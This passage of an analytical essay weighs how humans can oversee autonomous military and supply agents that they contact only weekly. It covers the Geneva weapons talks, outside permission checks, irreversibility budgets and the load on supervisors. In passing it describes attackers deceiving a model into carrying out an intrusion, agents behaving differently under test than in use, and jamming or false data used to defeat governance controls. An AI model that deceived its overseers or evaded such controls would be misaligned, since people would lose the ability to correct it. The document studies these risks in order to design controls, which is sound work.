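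Critics can reply that a frightened operator with a few seconds to decide doesn't show the victim much respect either. If machines made fewer fatal errors, requiring a human decision would also lead to more deaths. Supporters have to say how many extra deaths they would accept to have a person decide, and experiments can't settle that question. The moral argument is also much weaker for supplies than for strikes. Some laws give citizens rights against fully automated decisions, but few people would say that a battalion is owed a human decision about its routine supplies.

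### How far the supporters go

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others. In a joint appeal with the ICRC's president in August 2026, he urged leaders to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". The proposed treaty and the appeal mainly concern the use of force. In *ICRC president* (2026), a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, applied the demand for human control to any technology or method of war, but she was still discussing the conduct of hostilities.

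Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, extends the argument to agents that plan operations and advise commanders. Its *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) treats meaningful human control as a matter of practical design. It asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time, or approves a target but cannot follow the system's reasoning. A weekly channel rules out real-time intervention by design. The organisation also warns that a system may comply during testing and behave differently in use, so it would probably not accept certification as a substitute for supervision.

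Annett and Giordano work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity. They want AI to support commanders, and they reject "autonomous agents as primary drivers" of military command. They include autonomous logistics among the fields that these systems are entering, so their argument applies most directly to the supply agent. Even they insist on human judgement only in "matters of consequence", a term they don't define.

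### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafted elements of a possible instrument. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirms that the group reached consensus on 4 September 2026.

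The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) calls on states to ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting its targets, its geographical scope, the number of its engagements and their "duration". But it doesn't set a maximum time for a weapon to operate alone or mention a contact interval. Another clause calls for weapons that people can deactivate in good time, "and/or" weapons that can deactivate or destroy themselves. A weapon with a built-in timer could apparently satisfy that clause without any link to a human.

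The draft covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It therefore excludes the supply agent and any agent that only prepares options for a commander.

The wording on duration may also have changed before September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported just after the agreement that the text was not yet public.

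States also disagree about what the text requires. According to a United Nations machine transcript, Türkiye stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the references to control don't require constant direct human control. It added that systems may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. On Türkiye's reading, a state could accept the text and still delegate by commander's intent.

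Many governments wanted to turn the elements into binding law. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that the November review conference start such negotiations. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

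The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Existing law still applies to these weapons, but the two-year mandate doesn't guarantee a limit on how long one may run without human contact.

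### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of this view point out that a person who must approve too much too quickly will approve almost anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes two cases from the Iraq war in which Patriot air-defence units fired on friendly aircraft. In the first, which involved a Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the launchers could fire. In the second case, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" status, meaning only to prepare them. The change automatically triggered an engagement, which the director either hadn't known or had forgotten would happen.

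ARI also cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which gets worse under time pressure. Supporters of human decisions can reply that these cases are an argument for better approval, in which the operator understands the system, knows the situation and has time to question a recommendation instead of approving it automatically.

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The proposal would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds.

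The evidence for a five-second minimum is fairly thin. One of the two studies ARI cites is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and judging traffic is a different task from judging whether a bus still carries soldiers. ARI also says that the difference between automatic and manual control loses its meaning when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. It does present the figure as a bare minimum that would also require training and good interfaces. The proposed change of default is more persuasive, since anyone who wanted to remove the human would have to justify it.

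ARI's rule addresses rushed decisions, but the problem with periodic contact is the long gap between decisions. An officer who has ten minutes to think on Monday still can't stop a lorry that left the previous Wednesday. A weekly channel can also cause rushed decisions. If the supply agent held all 1,400 of its weekly decisions for the Monday hour, the officer would have about 2.6 seconds for each, less than ARI considers enough for even minimal awareness. Spending five seconds on each would take almost two hours.

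### An enemy that will not wait

The other main objection, and the starting point for supporters of delegation by intent, is that a force that stops to ask will lose to one that doesn't. ARI accepts that speed and jamming favour autonomy.

ARI replies that the same conditions make errors more dangerous, because nobody can recall a system that has lost its link. They can also make errors more likely. The image recognition in the Pentagon's Project Maven was first trained on data from Afghanistan and needed new satellite images before it was useful in Ukraine. Enemies can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have used pieces of tape to make software read a stop sign as a speed limit. Annett and Giordano worry that two opposing automated systems could react to each other until the conflict escalates beyond human control, and they value commanders partly for their ability to slow things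 down.

Human approval also doesn't have to take much time. ARI quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who notes that a person could authorise the target and leave the steering to the weapon, as with today's homing missiles. This works well while the operator and weapon are in contact. It doesn't help a drone that finds a new target after losing contact, and requiring approval would sometimes force such a drone to abort its mission. For attacks on people, that is probably acceptable. A missile defence system with seconds to react is a much harder case, which is why ARI exempts it.

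Few supply decisions have to be made in seconds. If a depot takes six days to answer a question, an enemy may well exploit the delay, but the ministry could shorten it by having someone available to answer.

### The supply agent under this view

The ministry would first have to define "consequential". The arguments above suggest that a decision counts if nobody can undo it before the next contact, if it puts someone's life or health at risk, or if it settles what an unclear instruction means. Restocking a depot with socks meets none of these conditions, but drawing on a field hospital's reserve clearly meets at least one. Deciding whether a battalion on standby is "preparing to deploy" also counts, because that interpretation could determine hundreds of shipments, even if each one is trivial.

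A person would also decide which unit gets the forty generators, since the wording of the priority line doesn't settle it. If the agent could ask only at the Monday meeting, both units would go without power until then, which may be tolerable. But if a hospital ran short of blood on Tuesday, waiting for permission to release more could kill someone.

A ministry that took this view seriously would need a duty officer as well as the Monday hour. If one decision in twenty were consequential, the agent would refer ten a day to the officer. At five minutes each, they would take fifty minutes, which a defence ministry can surely staff. If the week's seventy cases all waited for Monday, each would get less than a minute. To meet Davidovic's objection, the officer would also need to see the units' original requests, because the agent's summary might leave out the fact that matters.

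The agent would still have to recognise which decisions to refer. If it misread an order and had no doubt about its reading, it would be no more likely to raise the order with a duty officer than with the Monday officer.

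## The case for limits enforced outside the AI system

Neither approach described so far reliably catches an agent that confidently misreads an order. Supporters of outside limits want controls that work regardless of what the agent has concluded. A company card with a $500 limit can't be used for a $600 purchase, even if the cardholder is sure the boss would approve.

In its strongest form, the argument is that the time between contacts matters less than the harm an agent can do before it has to stop. If software outside the agent caps that harm, and lowers the cap when people stop answering, a ministry could leave the agent alone for a week without relying on the agent's judgement or an officer's attention.

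### Permission outside the model

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, makes the military case in an article for the Modern War Institute. He points out that Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but nothing built into a system guarantees that judgement before an action is complete. He would build the commander's authority into the system so that it could not act without it.

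The permission check would run outside the AI model, at the point where an action takes effect. Oktenli supports this design by citing a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers convinced a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise, and it then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. Anyone who controls a model's inputs may be able to get it to ignore its own limits, but the same deception wouldn't affect a separate program that only compares the action with a list.

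Oktenli would also make the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives within a set time. This reverses the default of a system with a human on the loop. He would also tie autonomy to what an action affects. Low-stakes actions, such as repositioning a drone or collecting more sensor data, would still run at machine speed without approval, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

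### A delegation that cannot act

Most login systems assume that a user is present when software acts in their name. An agent that starts work by itself every morning has no user present, and the rules may have changed since anyone last logged in. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework, AgentBound, that splits the agent's authority into two levels.

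The owner signs a standing delegation, which specifies the agent, the widest range of actions it may ever be allowed, its schedule and a final expiry date. The standing delegation only allows a separate service to issue short-lived task delegations, and the agent cannot act without one. Before each cycle of work, the service fetches the owner's current rules and issues a task delegation with a narrower scope, its own expiry time and a reference to the exact version of the rules.

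The service then checks each action against the permission, the owner's rules, and the target system's description of what the action changes and whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest result applies, so a reviewer cannot approve something the permission forbids. The service also signs a receipt that records the action and the rules used, so an auditor can rerun the decision later.

For the supply agent, the ministry could sign a six-month standing delegation and have the service issue a new permission every morning. If the officer decides on Wednesday that standby battalions don't count as preparing to deploy, the new rule applies from Thursday. If a depot clerk reports a serious fault on Tuesday and a duty officer withdraws the standing delegation, the agent's last permission runs out by Wednesday morning.

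But this arrangement doesn't reduce the agent's authority when people stop paying attention. If the officer is ill for a month, the service will keep issuing permissions under rules nobody is reviewing. Kaul and colleagues also haven't published any test results yet, and their guarantees apply only if every action goes through the checkpoint and nobody has stolen the signing keys.

A lease that only human contact can renew would close the gap. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes leases for agents on supercomputers. A machine may always take reversible actions, but it may take irreversible ones only while it holds an unexpired lease. The machine times the lease from when it sent its last status signal and subtracts a safety margin, so it stops taking irreversible actions before the lease expires on the coordinating computers.

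The signal in that design is automatic, so it shows that the machine is working but not that a person has looked at anything. A ministry would have to make renewal depend on the officer's confirmation on Monday. An eight-day lease would then lapse the day after a missed meeting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the total time an agent can exist, so that one left running without its supervising program shuts down.

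### A budget for irreversible actions

Oktenli warns that steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm, and that a control that checks each step separately cannot detect the sequence. Matching authority to the target, as he suggests, still means judging one action at a time. A running total across actions would address the problem more directly.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes such a total for military agents and calls it an irreversibility budget. Each action *a* has a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. A database query that changes nothing scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. After *t* actions, the agent has used

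I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

The commander sets a budget, I_B. When I_C(t) reaches I_B, the agent must pause and ask a person to authorise more. It must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so that the commander can intervene before it runs out.

Suppose the ministry assigns these invented scores to the supply agent's 200 daily decisions:

| Decision | Score | Number per day | Budget used per day |
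|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer that a lorry can bring back | 0.002 | 190 | 0.38 |
| Shipment of medicine that cannot return to stock | 0.04 | 8 | 0.32 |
| Draw of 1% on a field hospital's reserve | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 200 | 1.00 |

Ordinary use is 7 a week, so the ministry sets the limit at 8. On Tuesday the agent starts wrongly treating standby battalions as preparing to deploy, and it draws on the hospital's reserve 20 times a day instead of twice. Its permissions allow each draw, so a check on single actions passes them all, and the reserve runs out on Saturday.

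The 18 extra draws add 2.7 a day to the budget's running total, which is 1.0 on Monday evening and 4.7 on Tuesday evening. The total reaches 8 late on Wednesday, and the agent has to stop with about 60% of the reserve left. This is the most convincing answer to the problem of a confidently mistaken agent, because it works even if the agent never doubts its reading of the order. However, the budget would miss the same mistake if it affected only transfers that each add little to the total. Even if all 1,400 decisions in a week sent clothing to the wrong battalions, they would add only 2.8.

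### Fifty buyers and one price spike

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a related idea in a simulation similar to the supply agent's work. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner would tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then made buying look sensible to all fifty at once.

Every order passed its own check, but the total exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents, the total reached 48 times the limit. When each order's likely unrecoverable loss counted against a budget shared by all the agents, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit. With a circuit breaker that halted the agents only after losses became visible, the total ended at 2.2 times the limit when news of the losses arrived late. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a weekly review alone.

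The shared budget also blocked useful work. It let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and once the agents had spent it, even routine orders had to wait for the next period. When one group of agents misbehaved, giving groups separate budgets raised the share of a well-behaved group's work that went through from 48% to 89%. The ministry could likewise give medical stores their own budget, so that clothing deliveries would continue after the agent exhausted the medical budget on Wednesday.

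### When a check-in doesn't happen

Sahoo measures silence separately from the budget, as the time since the last successful check-in:

SF(t) = t − t_last

At each check-in, the agent presents its current assessment, its plan, the commitments it has made and what has changed, and the operator confirms or corrects this account. If the check-in doesn't happen, or the operator cannot confirm the account, the agent may take only reversible actions until they agree on an up-to-date account. If a Monday meeting were cancelled, the supply agent would have to stop drawing on hospital reserves but could continue ordinary transfers.

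Both measures feed into a Control Quality Score, the lowest of six measures between 0 and 1. The other four include how well the agent interprets orders and how far it changes course when corrected. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it needs explicit approval for each action, and below 0.2 it falls back on a preset safe behaviour. Software outside the agent imposes these restrictions by removing tools, so the agent cannot reason its way around them.

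The measure for silence is 1 − SF(t)/SF_max, where SF_max is the longest acceptable silence. With SF_max at seven days, the supply agent would lose its authority to take irreversible actions after 2.8 days and enter the safe state after 5.6, even if every meeting took place on time. To avoid restrictions all week, SF_max would have to be at least 17.5 days. The budget has the same problem, because its measure is 1 − I_C(t)/I_B. With a limit of 8, an ordinary workload would trigger the restrictions on Thursday. A ministry may well want authority to narrow as the week goes on, but it should choose this deliberately before the system is in use.

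Sahoo has demonstrated the framework on an invented mission, not in a field trial. Eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and check in every 15 minutes. After 23 minutes, false sensor data misleads three of them. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score falls to 0.58, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander resets the drone's assessment, and by minute 45 everything is back to normal.

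The example shows how the parts fit together, but Sahoo acknowledges that the six measures still need calibration. The commander stays in contact throughout, so the scenario never tests the rule on missed check-ins, the part that matters most for a weekly channel.

### Who sets the scores

All of this depends on somebody assigning sensible scores. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 software tools for AI agents into five classes, from reading data to disclosing it to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, the new ratings matched the draft in only 75 cases and were higher in 67. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The reasons for the differences included whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could undo it.

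Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an agent to restore an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased work that someone else had added later.

A lorry carrying generators can still turn around on Wednesday, but by Monday the battalion may have connected them to its field kitchens and given its old ones away. A transfer that should score 0.002 with daily contact may therefore need a much higher score with weekly contact, so the ministry cannot simply copy scores from an office that checks its agents every day.

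Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the resources available. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) shows formally that an action may be impossible to reverse within one budget but possible within a larger one. A depot needs spare lorries to bring back shipments sent by mistake, and three lorries would not be enough to bring back a thousand shipments in the same week.

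This last problem makes a simple sum of scores unreliable. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared shock cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Adding up separate charges then let losses exceed the limit in 59% of runs while the accounts still looked safe. Mohammadi considers Sahoo's simple sum suitable for sparse activity under human supervision but not for dense fleets of agents.

Supporters can reply that scores don't have to be exact if the errors are on the cautious side. When Mohammadi set charges at half their true level, the agents silently overspent in 32% of runs. At four times the true level, only 5% of the proposed spending went through. That would severely hamper operations, but staff would notice it at once and could correct it.

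Caution leads to more approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through their strictest main gate, which would have triggered a request at the harmful step in all 29 attacks they could assess, but also about 1.6 requests per harmless run. That rate is tolerable when someone nearby can answer, but with weekly contact each request could mean days of waiting.

Engineers can also make more actions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the affected data before any destructive step. It notes that a copy cannot recall a sent email, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests moving irreversible steps later in the work. A depot could apply this by holding disputed generators at a transit point near both units until Monday, which would be much easier than getting them back from a battalion.

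### An enemy who cuts the link

Supporters of delegation by intent can object that if an agent loses its powers when it loses contact, an enemy can take them away by jamming the link. Sahoo describes a related threat, "denial-of-governance", in which an enemy feeds in false data until the rules restrict agents that are working properly. Sahoo proposes varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping them secret and rehearsing such attacks. These measures make the restrictions harder to trigger on purpose, but they do little against plain jamming, because a long enough silence will cross any threshold.

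An agent can keep working after its authority is narrowed. A supply agent whose communications are jammed could still move ordinary stock, and a longer lease would preserve its other powers for a known time. A grace period also keeps one lost message from disabling the agent. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their status, has a server treat an agent as unreachable only after 2.5 reporting intervals without a message. That works for software that reports every minute, but on a weekly channel it would mean more than two weeks of silence, so scheduling a second attempt on Tuesday would be more sensible.

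The objection that inaction can also do irreversible harm is harder to answer. Sahoo's budget counts the agent's actions but not its failures to act. If the Monday meeting doesn't take place and a hospital runs short of blood on Tuesday, an agent limited to reversible actions cannot send any, because blood that has left cold storage cannot go back into stock. Oktenli's rule of failing toward inaction suits a blood bank badly, though it suits his example of a strike near civilian infrastructure, where a missed opportunity usually does less harm than a wrongful attack.

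The ministry would have to write exceptions in advance, such as a fixed quantity of blood that the agent may always release. Each exception brings back some risk of a wrong shipment, but the fixed quantity limits the possible loss.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

Official advice has moved in this direction. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting AI agents. TinyFish quotes the guidance's advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature.

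An international group of AI safety experts that met in Singapore the same month adopted a similar principle on human oversight. The group accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task, but wants them to make structured decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It recognises several forms of oversight, including approval in advance, live monitoring and batch review, where people check many actions together. It also supports graduated autonomy, in which approval requirements relax as an agent demonstrates reliability. The group wants stop controls to work outside the agent's own reasoning.

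A weekly meeting can serve as batch review, so it could fit this principle for reversible work, although reviewers may miss a good deal when they check many decisions at once. The principle doesn't set a maximum interval between reviews. For the supply agent, the ministry might begin with daily contact and a small budget, then lengthen the interval once several months of records show what it cost to reverse the agent's mistakes. It should increase the budget slowly, because a clean record with small powers is weak evidence about how the agent would use larger ones.

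### Forty generators under a valid permission

In the dispute over the last forty generators, software outside the agent can confirm that the agent's permission is current, that the transfer fits within the budget and that another lorry could bring the generators back, but it cannot determine which unit should get them. For that, the ministry still needs a clear statement of intent or a duty officer who can be reached by phone.

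Oktenli accepts a version of this point, since he would keep the model's own safeguards as a first layer. Kaul and colleagues present their framework as an addition to training a model well. Outside limits cap the damage from some bad choices but don't improve those choices. For example, the battalion whose departure was postponed would still get its winter clothing, and the shipment would use 0.002 of the week's budget of 8.

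## How much a weekly channel can correct

The three positions depend on different answers to five questions. How much can people correct if they see an agent's work only at set times? Does an AI system ask for guidance when its instructions don't settle a case? What does it do when it acts alone? Can armed forces and governments oversee it in practice? Who is accountable for a decision that nobody reviewed?

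Much of the question about correction can be answered with arithmetic. The results for the hypothetical supply agent assume that work arrives at a steady rate all week, including weekends. They don't predict what would happen at a real depot, but they show which quantities matter and how quickly some of them grow.

### Thirty-five decisions before an answer

Suppose the line about units preparing to deploy determines 10 of the agent's 200 decisions each day, and a case that raises doubt about the line's meaning comes up at a random time in the week. The wait for the next meeting could be anywhere from minutes to almost seven days, with an average of 3.5 days. If the agent keeps applying its own reading, it will make an average of 35 such decisions before the officer can answer, and 70 in the worst case.

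For a contact interval of *T* days and a line that settles *r* decisions a day, the mean is *rT*/2 and the maximum is *rT*. With *r* at 10, this gives:

| Contact interval | Mean wait | Mean number of decisions affected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 5 | 10 |
| 3.5 days | 1.75 days | 17.5 | 35 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 35 | 70 |
| 28 days | 14 days | 140 | 280 |

If there is a 20% chance that the agent's reading is wrong, the expected number of wrong decisions under weekly contact is 7. No officer would ever see a week with 7 errors, though, because either the reading is right and none of the 35 decisions are wrong, or it is wrong and all of them are wrong in the same way.

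The officer can undo only those errors whose shipments can still be recalled. Suppose the depot can recall goods for three days, after which the receiving unit has unpacked and issued them. If the misreading starts just after a meeting, 70 wrong shipments have left by the following Monday. The depot can recall the 30 from the last three days, but not the other 40. Averaged over all possible starting times, about 11 of the 35 wrong shipments are beyond recall. Daily contact would reduce that number to zero, and a second weekly meeting, halfway between Mondays, would bring the average below one. A ministry should therefore compare the contact interval with the recall period before debating whether a week is too long. It can shorten the interval, or lengthen the recall period by holding doubtful goods at a transit point.

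The same arithmetic also supports weekly meetings. Left uncorrected for six months, the misreading would affect about 1,820 decisions. Correcting it at a meeting after one week limits that to 70. Occasional correction prevents most of the harm from mistakes that repeat, but a single irreversible act still calls for an earlier human decision or an outside limit such as an irreversibility budget.

### The hour on Monday

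All of this assumes that the officer has time to answer the question at the next meeting. If each answer takes five minutes, the officer can answer twelve questions in the hour. If the agent raises 14 a week, the backlog grows by two a week, and after six weeks it would fill a whole meeting. If the officer takes questions in order, a new one then waits an extra week, so the mean wait rises from 3.5 days to 10.5 and the mean number of decisions affected rises from 35 to 105. Even if the agent averages only ten questions a week, more than twelve will arrive in about one week in five if they arrive at random.

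Nobody has published such figures for a military supply agent, but a software research project gives a rough idea of the load. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. The agent woke 211 times, and the project log contains 25 escalations and nine decisions that only the person could make. At the same rate, a week would bring 17 or 18 escalations, too many for the Monday hour, but only about six decisions reserved for the person, which would fit easily.

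The agent also kept each answer as a standing decision and reread it every time it woke, so one answer could settle later cases. That would help a depot a good deal, since many of its questions would concern the same few lines. But the system's builders reported only a single run, on a task whose result they could check, and it is much harder to check whether a battalion should have had priority.

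Questions are also only half the officer's work, because someone has to look for errors that the agent never flagged. At two minutes a record, the officer could read 30 records in the hour. If *k* of the week's *N* decisions are wrong, and the officer recognises a share *q* of the errors that come up, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* randomly chosen records is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − qk/N)ⁿ

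If 70 of 1,400 decisions are wrong and the officer recognises every error on sight, the chance of finding at least one in the sample is about 79%. But some errors are hard to recognise, since a crate of winter clothing sent to the wrong battalion looks much like one sent to the right battalion. If the officer recognises half of the errors, the chance drops to about 53%. If only 7 decisions are wrong, it is about 14% even for an officer who recognises every error.

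If the officer draws a fresh sample every Monday and has a 53% chance of catching the misreading each week, noticing it takes nearly two meetings on average, by which time the agent has made about 130 wrong shipments. With a 14% chance, it takes about seven weeks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 7 errors in a given week, the officer would have to read almost 490 records, which is about sixteen hours of work.

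The hour is too short to do both jobs fully. An officer who splits it evenly gives six answers and checks fifteen records, and the chance of noticing the 70 errors, if half of them are recognisable, falls to about 32%.

Better sampling would help more than extra time. If the agent's records show which line of the instructions determined each decision, the officer can review three records for each line instead of 30 at random. If every decision under a line is wrong and the officer has an even chance of recognizing the error in each record, reviewing three takes six minutes and reveals the problem about 88% of the time. However, that figure is correct only if the officer's three judgments are independent, and an officer who misreads the line in the same way as the agent will approve all three.

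### Ask, act or take a smaller step

An agent that does notice a doubt on Tuesday still has to do something until Monday. It should wait for an answer if the expected loss from a misreading exceeds the cost of the delay:

p × L > c × w

Here *p* is the chance that the agent has misread the instruction, *L* is the loss if it has, *c* is the loss from each day's delay, and *w* is the number of days until the next contact.

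Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of misreading an instruction, acting on a misreading causes a loss of 100, and each day of delay causes a loss of 8. The expected loss from acting immediately is 20. With daily contact, the mean wait is half a day, for a loss of 4, so the agent should ask and wait. With weekly contact, the mean wait is 3.5 days, for a loss of 28, so the agent should act despite having the same doubt. An agent that acts without an answer therefore isn't necessarily overconfident, since the people who set the timetable may have made waiting more harmful than acting.

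In this example, acting and waiting break even at a wait of 2.5 days. An agent with the timetable can use the actual wait instead of the average. If the meeting is at 9 a.m. on Monday, it should act at once in doubtful cases that arise before 9 p.m. on Friday and hold later ones for the meeting. The mean loss per doubtful case is then 16.4, compared with 20 for always acting and 28 for always waiting. This is still about four times the loss under daily contact.

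The agent can often take a partial step instead of acting in full or waiting. In the dispute over the forty generators, it could send ten to each unit and hold the other twenty at a transit point until Monday. Suppose this costs 3 in extra transport, reduces the delay cost to 2 a day because the most urgent needs are met, and leaves a loss of 30 if the agent has misread the line. With weekly contact, the expected cost is 3 + 7 + 6 = 16, less than either acting in full or waiting. With daily contact it is 10, while waiting would cost 4. Partial steps are therefore most useful when contact is rare, and a ministry that plans weekly meetings should spend some effort on making such steps possible.

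Whatever the agent does in the meantime, it should put the question on Monday's list, because the answer will apply to ten decisions a day from then on. When there are more questions than the officer has time to answer, the officer can rank them by how many future decisions each would settle and how much harm a mistake would do.

The rule has two serious weaknesses. The first is that the agent itself estimates *p*. If it puts the chance of misreading at 2% when the real chance is 20%, it will calculate an expected loss of only 2 and act even with daily contact. The second arises when acting and waiting are both dangerous. If a wrong release of blood has an expected loss of 200 and each day without blood causes a loss of 500, an agent following the rule will release the blood. That is the lesser harm, but the ministry has still accepted an expected loss of 200 that a phone call could have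 avoided.

### What a supervisor knows after a week away

People who supervise automation tend to lose track of what it is doing, and then respond slowly or badly when it fails. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Human control of AI systems* links it to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Rio–Paris Flight 447, in which the operators could not work out what had gone wrong or fix it.

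In a widely cited 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge, until the system failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a similar experiment, in which thirty people ran a simulated control task at different levels of automation and had to handle several failures.

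*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and its implications for AI agents. More automation generally improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but people then know less about the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. This pattern is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect", after the line "the higher they are, the further they fall".

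These experiments mostly concern people who take over in the middle of a task. The Monday officer hasn't been watching at all, so knows less about the situation, but has an hour to catch up where a pilot may have seconds. The measured reaction times therefore don't apply, but the officer still has to reconstruct what happened before judging it, and this takes up meeting time. If catching up takes ten minutes, ten answers fit in the hour instead of twelve.

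Giving the supervisor a real decision seems to help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified targets for pilots. Pilots who controlled the weapon release responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those whose computer also released the weapon. A depot could apply this by having the officer decide three or four of the week's hardest cases before seeing the agent's choices. The officer would get some practice, and any disagreement would be informative.

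The form of the Monday report probably matters too. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a short playback of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks, which researchers built to help people operating several drones resume work after an interruption. A bookmarked timeline of the week would suit the officer better than a list of 1,400 shipments, provided that software other than the agent chooses the bookmarks. If the agent chooses them, Davidovic's objection about selected evidence applies to the report too.

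At 14 questions and 30 checks a week, each agent takes 130 minutes to supervise, so a full-time officer could in theory handle 18. But Richard and colleagues find that oversight gets worse when one person monitors several systems under time pressure, and that the time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, often ahead of experience. They give the example of an agent that continuously proposes moving units between tasks. The agent's output determines how much the officer has to review, regardless of staffing, and the officer has the least time for each proposal when operations are busiest.

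Their review covers 240 testing practices from 26 documents and about a dozen interviews, but they didn't test any agents. They name supervision as the largest gap in current testing, because nobody has set criteria for how much awareness, time or workload is acceptable. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in complex industrial processes, question the underlying research. They report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. If they are right, nobody can calculate from the laboratory results how well a depot officer would do after a week away.

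### Whether the correction takes hold

The calculations so far don't account for errors that remain after the officer answers. An agent with a memory may have stored its old conclusions in several places. By the time the officer rules that standby battalions don't count as preparing to deploy, the agent may have listed one as a priority unit in its notes, booked transport on that basis and passed the listing to a second agent that plans routes.

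According to Richard and colleagues, current systems can keep both outdated and corrected memories without the agent being able to tell which is valid, and corrections often fail to spread across sessions and subordinate agents. If three of the ten daily decisions still used the old listing, another 21 would go wrong before the next meeting, while the officer would have every reason to think the problem was fixed.

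In a small case from Nijkamp and colleagues, one of their agent's worker sessions stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which left a machine idle. They added a rule to every worker's instructions, but the fault happened again. They then changed the surrounding software so that a worker couldn't stop while its job was running, and the fault didn't come back. This supports those who would put limits outside the model, at least for rules simple enough to enforce there.

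A ministry can test for this with little effort. After each meeting, it can rerun the past week's disputed cases without shipping anything and see whether the agent now decides them differently. Richard and colleagues also discuss keeping a frozen copy of the system as certified and giving it a sample of the same live cases. Differences between the copy's decisions and the working agent's would show how far a week's accumulated memory had changed the agent's behaviour, and those cases could go to the top of Monday's list. But this comparison will not reveal an instruction that both have misread from the start.

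### Settling questions before the work begins

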